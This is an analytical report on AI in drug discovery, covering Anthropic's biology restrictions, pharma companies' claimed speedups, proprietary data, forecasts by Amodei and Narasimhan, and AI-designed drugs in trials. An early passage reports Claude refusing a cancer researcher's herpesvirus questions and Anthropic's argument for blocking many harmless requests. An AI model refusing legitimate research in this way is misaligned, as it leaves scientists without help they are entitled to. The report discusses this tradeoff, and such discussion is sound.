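Some biosecurity researchers want protection that doesn't depend on one company's decisions. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments tend to respond to AI risks only after a model has surprised them, as happened when Mythos proved able to find and exploit flaws in important software. SecureBio wants "biosecurity assurance infrastructure" in place before a model causes a similar surprise in biology. Anthropic's limits alone wouldn't provide this protection, because the company can relax them and they don't bind its competitors.

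Working scientists have the opposite complaint, that the restrictions block legitimate research. Claude refused to answer questions about herpesviruses from Stephen Francis, the brain tumour researcher. Such false alarms are hard to eliminate because herpesviruses belong to virology, and a system given only the question can't confirm that the person asking it studies cancer.

Trusted access would help someone like Francis if his institution qualified, but it would unfairly favor large institutions. A large drugmaker or a wealthy university already has biosafety committees, security staff and lawyers who can complete an application. A small company may have none of these, and one that relies on outside laboratories, as Mithril Medicine did, could be difficult to vet. Anthropic's discounted seats for academic and nonprofit groups don't solve this problem, because the biology block applies to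 those seats too.

Anthropic concedes that it will continue to flag some harmless requests by mistake. It argues that giving a scientist a weaker answer does less harm than helping an attacker who could cause a catastrophe, so it can be right to block thousands of harmless requests to prevent one dangerous project.

The argument for restriction is strongest where Fable can do something an attacker couldn't do otherwise. It looks weaker for protein design, because Claude used publicly available design programs in the August tests, and the generally available Opus 4.8 found binders at almost the same rate as the restricted Mythos Preview. But those programs normally take an expert days or weeks to run, and Claude ran them almost unaided. A model that supplies that expertise could make public tools more dangerous, even if it adds little to what an expert can do with them.

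### What the limits cost Anthropic

How much business Anthropic loses depends partly on how much worse Opus is at the work in question. For forming hypotheses, the difference appears to be large. Anthropic says that in a blind comparison, its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. However, the judges were Anthropic's own employees, and their preferences don't show whether the hypotheses would be confirmed in a laboratory.

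The gap between Fable and Opus models has probably grown since the first Fable model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scored 29.0%, within the margin of error of Fable 5's score, but Fable 5.1 later scored almost 24 points higher than Opus 5. The test covers several sciences, and Anthropic ran the Fable models with their safeguards on, so Opus 5 completed any biology tasks that the classifier blocked. Fable 5.1's lead might have been larger without those fallbacks. Opus 5.5 may since have narrowed the gap.

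The loss is smaller for routine work. Much of the help drug companies buy from Anthropic today is with data analysis, programming and documents, and Opus models can do a good deal of it. Work on Enveda's manufacturing records, for example, doesn't require designing a new molecule.

Misuse is easier to detect if the AI company keeps records of what customers ask, but a drugmaker with an unpatented molecule may not want a supplier to hold those records. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data-retention problems among the causes of Anthropic's difficult third quarter. In response to these problems, Anthropic developed a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer's staff do any human review by default. It planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

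A customer frustrated by Anthropic's restrictions would find similar ones at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI offers less restricted models to select institutions that have service agreements with it, after considering their governance, biosafety and security controls. A drugmaker that switched would probably have to be vetted again, so OpenAI's advantage would depend on whether it approved the customer sooner or blocked fewer requests afterwards.

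Models that anyone can download pose a different threat, because a company can run one on its own computers, keep its data private and remove safeguards that obstruct its work. Such models can already be useful in this field. DeepSeek V3, for example, powered the best agent in the Duke University protein design benchmark. A large drugmaker with its own engineers could combine such a model with the same public design programs that Claude used, but it would have to maintain the system itself and might still prefer a stronger model for open-ended research.

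Competitors can also try to copy Anthropic's models through distillation, which means collecting large numbers of a model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic warns that people could then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. It has made Fable 5.1 harder to distill. If a competitor succeeded, Anthropic would lose sales to a product based on its own work, and its biology restrictions would protect the public less.

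For now, the restrictions probably lose Anthropic more business in advanced research than in everyday analysis. That could change if Fable and Mythos keep improving faster than Opus, because unvetted customers would miss out on more with each release. Admitting more companies to the verification programme would recover some of that business without opening the restricted abilities to everyone.

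## How drugmakers describe their own use of AI

Large drug companies mostly describe AI as a way to do their own research faster. Several gave figures for the gain in 2026, but usually without enough detail for outsiders to check them. On 20 November, Reuters reported that seven of the largest had sped up early-stage work, in some cases by half (also published by Ya Libnan as *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, 2026). None of the seven credits Claude with saving time in that article, although at least two have agreements with Anthropic.

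### Bristol Myers Squibb

Bristol Myers Squibb chief executive Chris Boerner said at the launch of Claude Science in June that the company uses AI to screen every small-molecule candidate, and a large share of its larger molecules, before they reach a wet lab (MedCity News, *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO*). He added that the company wants to use AI to cut its drug development cycle times by 30% and is well on its way to beating that target.

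Bristol Myers Squibb calls its method "Predict First". Its models estimate several properties of a proposed molecule at once, and chemists use the estimates to decide which molecules to make. Payal Sheth, who leads therapeutic discovery sciences at the company, says in NVIDIA's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry’s Most Advanced AI Factory* that this reserves laboratory experiments for the molecules most likely to succeed.

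Boerner's figure of 100% for small molecules measures how widely the company uses AI, not how well the AI works. A screen can also reject good molecules. The company could learn how often this happens only by making and testing some of the rejected molecules, and it hasn't published such a rate with these claims.

The 30% target is hard to assess too. "Cycle time" could mean the whole path from target to approval or a single round of designing and testing molecules. A 30% cut would save 3.6 years on a twelve-year development but only 3.6 weeks on a twelve-week round. MedCity News gives neither the starting point nor the deadline.

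Any savings the company had made by June can't have had much to do with its agreement with Anthropic, which was then six weeks old. Bristol Myers Squibb (2026) announced on 20 May that more than 30,000 employees would get Claude. By then it had been investing in AI for over three years, and its staff already had unlimited access to leading models through an internal platform. The company said its software engineers would use Claude Code, but for research, drug development and manufacturing it promised only to "evaluate the potential" of Claude. It has since begun the trial-planning project with Anthropic described earlier.

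One use Bristol Myers Squibb is considering for Claude is drafting paperwork such as clinical study reports, which could shorten the wait between the end of a trial and the application to the regulator. The company's work on automating paperwork also began before the agreement. Greg Meyers, its technology chief, says in McKinsey's *Bristol Myers Squibb CDTO Greg Meyers on biopharma’s AI-enabled future* that the company had a chatbot answering questions from private documents by January 2023 and later began automating large parts of clinical study reports.

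Research chief Robert Plenge says the aim is a higher probability that each programme is the right one, not "speed for its own sake" (Robinson, 2026, in *BMS*). That would be worth more than a faster start because so many drugs fail in phase 2, but the company will need years of trial results to know whether it has succeeded.

Some of Bristol Myers Squibb's longest waits are in trials that better screening can't shorten. In the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Boerner moved the expected result of a large trial of milvexian, a blood thinner, from late 2026 to early 2027. The trial ends only after a set number of medical events, which were happening more slowly than planned. Trials of a different drug, for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease, were also late, partly because investigators were being strict about which patients they enrolled. Boerner said the agreements with Anthropic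 and Nvidia would help scientists understand diseases, design molecules faster and choose between programmes earlier, but he didn't say on the call how much time they would save.

He was also cautious at the Claude Science launch. "We don't want to get over our skis," he said, meaning that the industry shouldn't promise more than it can deliver. He gave talk of "curing cancer in our lifetime" as an example.

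#### Nvidia, Schrödinger and other suppliers

In July, Bristol Myers Squibb announced its second Nvidia computing cluster, which has eight rack-sized systems. The company has run its first cluster for about three years, and its researchers have used up the capacity. Erin Davis, who oversees research technology there, says every scientist will be able to use the new cluster without waiting or limits. The company needs the computing power to train its own biological models on decades of company data.

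Nvidia's *Bristol Myers Squibb Scales AI Across R&D to Accelerate Next-Generation Medicines* lists what the drugmaker has achieved with its first computing cluster. Scientists save weeks of manual work in the search for drug targets. The company has enlarged its library of compounds that make cells destroy cancer-causing proteins, and has trained a model that matched human accuracy in detecting tumours on CT scans. The most precise figure, a 55% cost saving, compares the cluster with the company's previous computing arrangements and does not measure the cost of developing a drug. Nvidia sold the company the hardware, so it has an incentive to choose flattering results.

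The agreement with Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, followed in August. Schrödinger supplies an AI agent called Bunsen that plans and runs physics-based simulations, in which a computer calculates how a molecule should behave from the forces between its atoms (Schrödinger, 2026). A second program, RetroSynth, works out how a laboratory could make the molecule. Schrödinger contrasts Bunsen with general-purpose agents, a category that includes Claude. Only selected customers have Bunsen so far, and Schrödinger expects to release it fully by the end of 2026, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Schrödinger and BMS Expand Drug Discovery Alliance With AI Co-Scientist Bunsen*.

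Bristol Myers Squibb also works with Chai Discovery on antibodies (Pennic, *Bristol Myers Squibb Partners with Chai Discovery for AI Antibody Design*, August 2026). In March, it expanded its ALS collaboration with insitro, according to BioWorld. The company calls this a "deliberate multi-vendor strategy".

Anthropic therefore supplies one part of a larger system, and probably one of the easier parts to replace. If Claude became too expensive or fell behind other models, employees could do much of the same writing and programming with another company's model. Replacing Claude would get harder as Bristol Myers Squibb connects it to more of its internal systems. Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams says Claude will have access to thousands of the drugmaker's data sources, and moving those connections, with their security checks and audit records, would take time.

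### Novo Nordisk and Genentech

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, announced its agreement with Anthropic on 16 September. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the two companies will first test Claude Science on a few research and development tasks where they expect the "greatest impact". Novo also expects Anthropic's models to strengthen its software development. It disclosed no financial terms.

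Novo chief executive Mike Doustdar said the partnership would "supercharge" research and development, and the company wants to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company". It is unclear how to measure that, and a company could use AI more than any other without producing more medicines than before. Jensen describes a "war of superlatives" among drugmakers over AI. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, calls its new cluster the most powerful in the life sciences.

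In November, Novo told Reuters that AI had cut the rounds of designing, making and testing molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. If the rounds run one after another, the work takes 12 weeks instead of 64, a cut of about 80%. The agreement with Anthropic could not account for a cut that large, because Novo had announced it only nine weeks earlier. Novo may have used Claude in other ways before the agreement, but it didn't mention Claude in connection with these figures.

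Better predictions can reduce the number of rounds, because chemists start with molecules closer to what they need. But shortening each round probably also requires making and testing the molecules faster, which depends largely on the laboratory.

Several drugmakers are turning to laboratory automation for this reason. Genentech, part of the Swiss group Roche, describes its approach as a "lab in a loop", in which models propose molecules, the laboratory tests them, and researchers use the results to improve the models. Its August demonstration with Anthropic's hardware standard, described earlier, suggests that Claude could coordinate the instruments in such a system while other models design the molecules. Plenge told Reuters that Bristol Myers Squibb's next step is to connect its models to automated laboratories.

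### Novartis and Vas Narasimhan's board seat

Novartis is one of the few companies to give an average development time. Fiona Marshall, who leads its biomedical research, told Reuters that a project used to take three years on average to produce a drug candidate and now takes about 18 months to two years. She credited the company's data, which it can now use "in a much more sophisticated way". Novartis also said that AI tools helped it find five targets it is prioritising for kidney disease. It named no AI product in either case.

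Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, is the drug industry's best-known advocate of Anthropic's tools. At the Claude Science launch he said that tools like those shown there could bring the delay in finding information "down almost to zero", and that the effect on public health could be "massive". As a director, he has a legal duty to act in Anthropic's interests, so his praise is not that of an ordinary customer. He also answers to Novartis's shareholders, which gives him good reason to present the company as a leader in AI.

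His doubts deserve more weight, because they help neither company's sales pitch. At the same launch he said that AI hadn't solved the problem of choosing the right target. In June he thought AI might raise the share of drugs that succeed in trials from 8% to 16%, but by November he expected 12%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, a news aggregator that cites The Decoder. He also rejected the AI industry's hopes of curing cancer in five to ten years, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares.

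The board seat could become awkward as Anthropic's drug work grows. The food allergy project with Divergence Labs, for example, could produce a competitor to Novartis's Xolair. Directors normally leave the room when a board discusses something that poses a conflict of interest for them, but that becomes less practical if conflicts become frequent.

### The reports of halved discovery times

Reuters wrote that AI had cut the time it takes to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic "by as much as half". All seven companies (GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk, AstraZeneca and Sanofi) said they now use AI to design molecules, pick the most promising ones and identify safety risks. Only some gave figures, which the table lists along with Boerner's target from June.

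| Company | Stage | Baseline | Result or forecast | Programmes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | Project start to drug candidate | 3 years on average | About 18 months to 2 years | Not given |
| Novo Nordisk | Designing, making and testing molecules | About 8 rounds of 8 weeks | 3 rounds of 4 weeks | Not given |
| Sanofi | Choosing a dose for trials | A separate dose-selection study | At least 1 year saved | 1 |
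| Sanofi (forecast) | Early discovery | Not given | 20–25% less time within 2 years, perhaps half within 5 | More than 100 |
| Bristol Myers Squibb (target) | "Cycle times" | Not given | 30% less time | Not given |

None of these figures covers the whole path from an idea to the first human trial. Novartis stops counting when it has a candidate, which must still go through animal safety tests. Novo's figure covers only the rounds of molecule design. Sanofi's saving comes later, in human trials of lunsekimig, an asthma treatment. Sanofi says an AI-enabled approach helped it turn early biological findings into clinical decisions, so it could skip a dose-finding study. Saving a year is a large gain for one drug, but Sanofi would lose that year again if later trials showed that the dose was wrong.

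The Novartis average, a cut of between a third and a half, is the closest to the headline's claim. Claude's life science products can explain little of that cut. A project that took 18 months to two years and finished in November 2026 must have started between November 2024 and May 2025. The first of those products came out at least five months after the project started, and Claude Science came out when the project was mostly over.

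An average like this can also understate how long projects take if it leaves out unfinished ones. Suppose a company starts ten projects on the same day, and four produce a candidate within two years while the other six need three years or more. An average taken after two years can include only the four quick projects, so it will be under two years however slow the rest are. Marshall didn't say whether Novartis corrects for this. Its mix of projects may also have changed, and some kinds of molecule are quicker to design than others. A more convincing analysis would include every project that began in a given year, even those later abandoned, and compare projects that used AI heavily with similar ones that didn't.

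Bristol Myers Squibb told Reuters that it would not have developed one of its drug candidates for sickle cell anaemia without its AI systems. If that's true, it matters more than saving a few months, because the disease has few good treatments. The claim can't be checked, since nobody can rerun the programme without AI. The company also credited its own systems rather than Claude.

Other estimates from 2026 vary widely. Reuters' *Factbox-Pharma sector doubles down on AI amid hopes of slashing costs, timelines* (2026), published in January, reported an industry forecast that AI would halve the time and cost of early development in the next three to five years. By July, the investment bank TD Cowen had surveyed 80 drug industry leaders and insiders and found that AI was cutting preclinical time and cost by as much as 70%, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).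 The 70% figure is the most favourable result and reflects what people in the industry believe about their projects, so the typical saving could be far smaller.

Sanofi's forecast is probably a better guide to what a large company can expect across all its work, because it covers more than 100 programmes. Matt Truppo, who leads computational and AI strategy in Sanofi's research organisation, expects a cut of at most a quarter in the next two years. He also said Sanofi may need some time to extend the gains beyond the diseases on which it has the most data.

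Other large companies have praised AI without giving figures. Pfizer's Albert Bourla calls it a "structural transformation opportunity", and AstraZeneca's Pam Cheng says it is producing "measurable efficiencies", according to BioSpace's *Deep Dive*. AstraZeneca's Sharon Barr told Reuters that the company uses AI in every part of discovery and development, though each use might save only a few hours.

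### Control of proprietary data

Drugmakers believe their data is their main advantage over AI companies. They have decades of results from testing many thousands of compounds in cells, animals and patients, including many failures they never published. A model trained only on public papers is trained mostly on successes. Without the right training data, Truppo said, a model "breaks down very quickly".

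Sanofi and Novo Nordisk both told Reuters that they don't give proprietary data to the leading AI laboratories for training. Novo can still use Claude Science under that rule, because a model can read data without being trained on it. If a chemist asks Claude about a table of test results, Claude can use the table in its answer, but the model doesn't change. If Anthropic trained a new version on the table, information from it could improve the answers that Novo's competitors get. Letting a model read data still requires trust, since the supplier may store what customers send it.

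Bristol Myers Squibb plans to let Claude draw on its scientific, clinical and regulatory records, with access controls and an audit trail. It also warns investors that sharing AI technologies with third parties may increase competitive, legal and cybersecurity risks. The warning is in a notice that accompanied its Nvidia announcement, reproduced in SynBioBeta's *Bristol Myers Squibb to Build the Most Powerful AI Factory*. The risk is real for a company whose unpatented molecules may be worth billions, although such notices are standard legal protection.

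AI companies want the data too. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a report by The Information, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been courting small biotech companies to get it, and Anthropic hopes to sell Claude Science to the same companies. Luca Giani of the investment firm Alumni Ventures told Reuters that AI companies are also looking to buy drug companies, partly for their data. A small biotech that needs money may accept such an offer, but a company the size of Novo does not need to.

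This helps explain why large drugmakers use several suppliers. They can keep the most valuable work, such as training models on their own results, on computers they control, and give outside models the tasks that reveal less. AstraZeneca has taken a similar approach with specialist companies, including a $1.5 billion partnership with insitro in October, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development*. Dividing the work this way limits both what any one supplier learns and how much of the work Claude can do.

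### Doubts among drugmakers

Drugmakers disagree about whether AI companies such as Anthropic are competitors or partners. Tony Wood, GSK's chief scientific officer, told Reuters that he views Anthropic "as another competitor", whereas Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo see AI companies more as partners. Aliza Apple of Eli Lilly thinks they can be both. She said Lilly first saw them as suppliers and increasingly sees them as collaborators. But they had no drug programmes of their own a year ago, she said, and it is "anyone's guess" what they will be doing a year from now.

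Apple is also the most openly sceptical of the executives Reuters quoted. She said that Amodei and the founders of Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug discovery, overstate what AI can do when they talk of curing all disease, and that "it would be great for them to cure one" before anyone discusses the rest. Apple has a commercial interest in this view. She runs TuneLab, which gives smaller biotech companies access to some of Lilly's internal models, so Lilly competes with Anthropic for some users. Lilly also has an AI agreement with Nvidia.

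She objects to the size of the promises, and Lilly is itself spending heavily on AI. The investment analyst Kevin Gade says in The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026) that if AI is going to work, it has to "apprentice under successful scientists over a long period of time". Most of those scientists work for drug companies. Anthropic can reach them by hiring them or by selling Claude to their employers, but the drugmakers' restrictions on data will limit how much it learns from selling Claude.

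## Whether faster research leads to more approved medicines

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The case that faster research will produce many more medicines therefore rests largely on forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made one of the boldest, while Vas Narasimhan of Novartis has made a more modest forecast that includes enough numbers to be tested.

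### Amodei's essay and his forecast to investors

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that with its help, biology and medicine would advance as far in five to ten years as human biologists would have in 50 to 100, and he calls this the "compressed 21st century". McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes this forecast before questioning it.

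His argument depends on his estimate that about one major advance a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such advances ten times as often, because the same few researchers tend to make them and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

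Turning that idea into an approved medicine took 11 more years. Amodei accepts in the essay that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and that a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. He also blames bureaucracy for some of the delay in human trials, and expects AI to find ways around such obstacles over time.

He sounded more certain on 10 November 2026, in a video for potential buyers of Anthropic's shares. He said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", Constantin reports. He attached the condition "if we do this right" to a separate prediction of an "age of miracles".

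The essay's timetable started only once powerful AI existed, and it set different goals for the four diseases, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). If the work still takes five to ten years from that point, then even at the fastest pace, powerful AI has to arrive before November 2031 for the new forecast to come true. For a disease to become a relic, a drug also has to cure or prevent nearly every case, not just win regulatory approval, and cancer is many diseases.

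### Narasimhan's estimates

At the Claude Science launch in June, Narasimhan said that a finished drug candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval and that AI could cut this to seven or eight. The Decoder reports that he divides the delays into finding information, running operations, and waiting for cell experiments, animal tests and human trials. He doesn't expect the third to shrink much. The first two make up roughly 40% of the total.

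The compressible 40% of a 12-year development is 4.8 years, so development would still take 7.2 years if AI removed all of it. Reaching eight years would require removing 83% of the compressible time, and reaching seven would require slightly more than all of it. If AI removed half, development would take 9.6 years. The 12 years begin with a finished drug candidate, so the time that Novartis and others report saving in early discovery would be in addition to these savings.

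Narasimhan also thought in June that AI could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, though by November he expected 12%. A company needs 12.5 candidates for each approval at 8%, 8.3 at 12%, and 6.25 at 16%.

The table compares the two kinds of improvement. Its last column shows how much the expected revenue from a candidate is worth at the start of development, relative to today, if investors want a return of 10% a year:

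relative value = (success rate ÷ 8%) × 1.10^(12 − years to approval)

| Scenario | Years to approval | Approvals per 100 candidates | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Half the compressible time removed | 9.6 | 8 | 1.26 |
| All of it removed | 7.2 | 8 | 1.58 |
| Success rate of 12% | 12 | 12 | 1.50 |
| Success rate of 16% | 12 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Success rate of 16%, all compressible time removed | 7.2 | 16 | 3.16 |

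The 10% return is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out development costs. Including them would probably favour the higher success rate, because a company now pays for 11.5 failures per approval and would pay for only 5.25 at a 16% success rate. Doubling the success rate also gives patients eight more drugs, whereas faster development gives them the same eight sooner.

Each year saved in development also gives a company another year of sales under patent, an advantage the table leaves out. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. Faster development could therefore lead to more medicines by encouraging companies to start more programmes.

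Even so, these estimates fall far short of Amodei's tenfold acceleration. With a 16% success rate, the industry would have to put five times as many candidates into human trials to get ten times as many approvals. His deadline is also tight. If development takes 7.2 years, a drug approved by November 2036 must be a finished candidate by about September 2029. At today's pace, it would have to have been finished by November 2024.

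### Why the target matters so much

Narasimhan expects much of the higher success rate to come from better safety predictions and better molecular properties. These improve the molecule but don't help if it acts on the wrong target.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of drug candidates act on a target that matters in the disease, and that 40% of those are safe and effective enough for approval. The overall success rate is then 8%. If AI doubled the second figure to 80%, the overall rate would rise to 16%, but even perfect molecules could not raise it above 20%. A similar limit applies as long as companies choose some wrong targets.

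Choosing the wrong target is also an expensive mistake, because many wrong targets are discovered only in phase 2. The economics publication ProMarket argues that AI has "largely conquered" the problem of choosing the wrong molecule but has barely touched the problem of choosing the wrong target. That overstates AI's success with molecules, since Claude's protein designs failed completely against one of Anthropic's targets. The contrast is still fair, because AI models can learn chemistry from large collections of reliable measurements, and for many diseases nobody has comparable data on the cause.

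McCarty notes, for example, that biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, even though it is the most studied microbe. They have to run the experiment to find out. McCarty therefore thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can be fully useful.

### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

Counts of AI-discovered drugs vary because people disagree about what qualifies. AI may have found the target, designed the molecule or only predicted how it would behave. FDA approval records don't note whether a company used AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Boston Consulting Group counted 75 drugs and vaccines entering trials, according to Fortune (2025).

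The table shows three of the most advanced drugs. The details come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026.

| Drug and developer | Disease | Stage | Results so far | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
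| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 3, about 320 patients | Better lung capacity in a phase 2a trial of 71 patients | Main results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials of 786 people each | None yet from phase 3 | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib will probably be the first of these to reach patients, and its results are strong. But they provide little evidence about whether AI can choose targets, because researchers already knew the target. Nimbus used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

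Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so if it is approved in early 2027, the process will have taken about seven years, which already matches Narasimhan's forecast for AI. But psoriasis drugs can be tested quickly, because doctors can see after 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

Rentosertib is a better test of the optimistic case. Insilico used AI to find the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. In the phase 2a trial, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

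That is encouraging in a disease that usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. But the 71 patients were split among the placebo and at least two doses, so the groups averaged fewer than 24 people, and a few unusual patients could have changed the result. The phase 3 trial treats patients for a year at 47 centres in China. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

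Generate, one of Anthropic's research partners, developed GB-0895 before their joint project. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. The trials will show whether AI can improve a drug for an established target, which is easier than finding a new target.

#### Failures and smaller successes

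Other candidates have done worse. Bilodeau (2026) lists several setbacks in the PharmaVoice article *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* An ALS drug from Verge Genomics never got beyond phase 1. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, had disappointing results with its lead drug, which was for malformed blood vessels in the brain, and a setback with another drug for a genetic tumour disorder. ProMarket reports that Recursion dropped the lead programme in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not hold up.

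Recursion has had better results with REC-4881, a drug for people who develop hundreds or thousands of precancerous polyps in the bowel. Patients' polyp burden fell by a median of 43% over three months, and most still had fewer polyps 12 weeks after they stopped taking the drug. Takeda made the molecule, and Recursion used AI to identify this disease as a use for it. Finding new uses for existing drugs is promising because companies already know something about their safety.

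Merck and Moderna use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour a personalised cancer treatment should attack, and they have announced that the treatment met its goals in a phase 3 trial. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) call this perhaps the most notable late-stage application of AI, but they distinguish such decisions about individual patients from developing new drugs.

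#### Success rates

Dubach calls a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues the first systematic study of the question. He reports that it found 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical average of 40–65%. If these molecules did as well as others in later phases, an increase in the phase 1 rate from the middle of the historical range to the middle of the newer one would lift the industry's success rate from 8% to about 13%, close to Narasimhan's latest estimate.

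That condition may not hold, because phase 1 doesn't show whether a drug works. Bilodeau reports that the advantage might not last in phase 2. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary published by Boston Consulting Group, Jayanth is more hopeful about the later phases, largely because many companies now use AI to find and check targets.

Too few AI drugs have completed phase 2 trials to settle the matter. If ten drugs finish phase 2 and four succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The comparison with other drugs may also be unfair, because success rates vary between diseases, and a group of AI drugs that includes older molecules with known safety records, such as REC-4881, should do well in phase 1 whatever AI contributed.

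Primack and Rychlewski report that a more recent paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The researchers found that AI had become good at identifying drug candidates, but that those candidates stalled in phase 2 trials as others do. They accept that drug development is slow, but point out that many of AI's supporters had promised to speed it up.

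### Whether human trials are the limiting step

Amodei suggested in an interview that AI would design drugs so good that trials might take one year. Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, replies that Amodei is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but clinics still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait for the results.

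Osteoporosis is her best example. Researchers can test these drugs unusually reliably in rats, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet this success rate hasn't been enough to attract investors, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. A trial has to show that the drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent even in people with weak bones, so companies typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

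Many drug developers share her view of trials. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest part. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him and the cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health but calls Amodei's objective impossible. A new drug usually spends seven years in human testing, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If Anthropic's muscular dystrophy antibody enters trials in late 2028 and takes that long, it will finish them in late 2035 and then still need regulatory review.

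Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals has a more basic objection. He says Vertex evaluated about 50 AI companies with a database of 10,000 compounds, and none independently produced a working drug (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). This counts against claims that AI can produce a drug alone, but it doesn't rule out that AI helps a drugmaker's own scientists, and most of what Anthropic sells is meant to help them.

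#### Better drugs and better choice of patients

Teslo's distinction is useful but too sharp, because a more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. The number of patients required falls with the square of the drug's effect. In the fictional Parkinson's trial described earlier, about 40 patients per group have to finish for a good chance of detecting a five-point improvement, while about ten would be enough for a ten-point improvement.

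Choosing patients better can also make trials smaller. If a drug works in only half of patients and a test can identify that half beforehand, the average effect among those enrolled doubles and the trial needs a quarter as many people. Clinics would still have to test twice as many people as they enrol, and finding a reliable test is a hard biological problem. Narasimhan thinks the benefit of better patient selection is unclear.

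The need to detect rare side effects limits how small trials can be. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one person in 1,000, investigators have to treat about 3,000 people. AI may keep some dangerous drugs out of trials by predicting toxicity from a molecule's structure, but a regulator is unlikely to accept a prediction in place of those patients. Each person in the rentosertib study must also complete a year of treatment, and enrolling fewer people would not shorten it.

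#### Recruitment, paperwork and regulation

Recruitment may be easier to speed up than treatment. The first patient in the GB-0895 trials received a dose in January 2026, and Generate expects to finish enrolling people in the first half of 2028. Recruitment should therefore take at least two of the roughly three years between the programme's start and its main results. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review in which Raynaud and colleagues propose using AI to recruit participants and to decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more testing. They also warn that these tools need validation before anyone relies on the promised savings.

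The investor Bijan Salehizadeh doubts that AI will have much effect on clinical trials. He told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects it to help with statistics and medical writing, but not with the "nitty gritty" of opening hundreds or thousands of clinics around the world, negotiating with them and enrolling patients.

Anthropic's most specific claim, which its founders made to investors, is that Claude can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". If each of a drug's three trial phases ends with a report that takes three months to write, eliminating that time would save nine months, or about 6% of twelve years. That would be worth a software subscription, but it's a small part of the 4.8 years that Narasimhan hopes to save.

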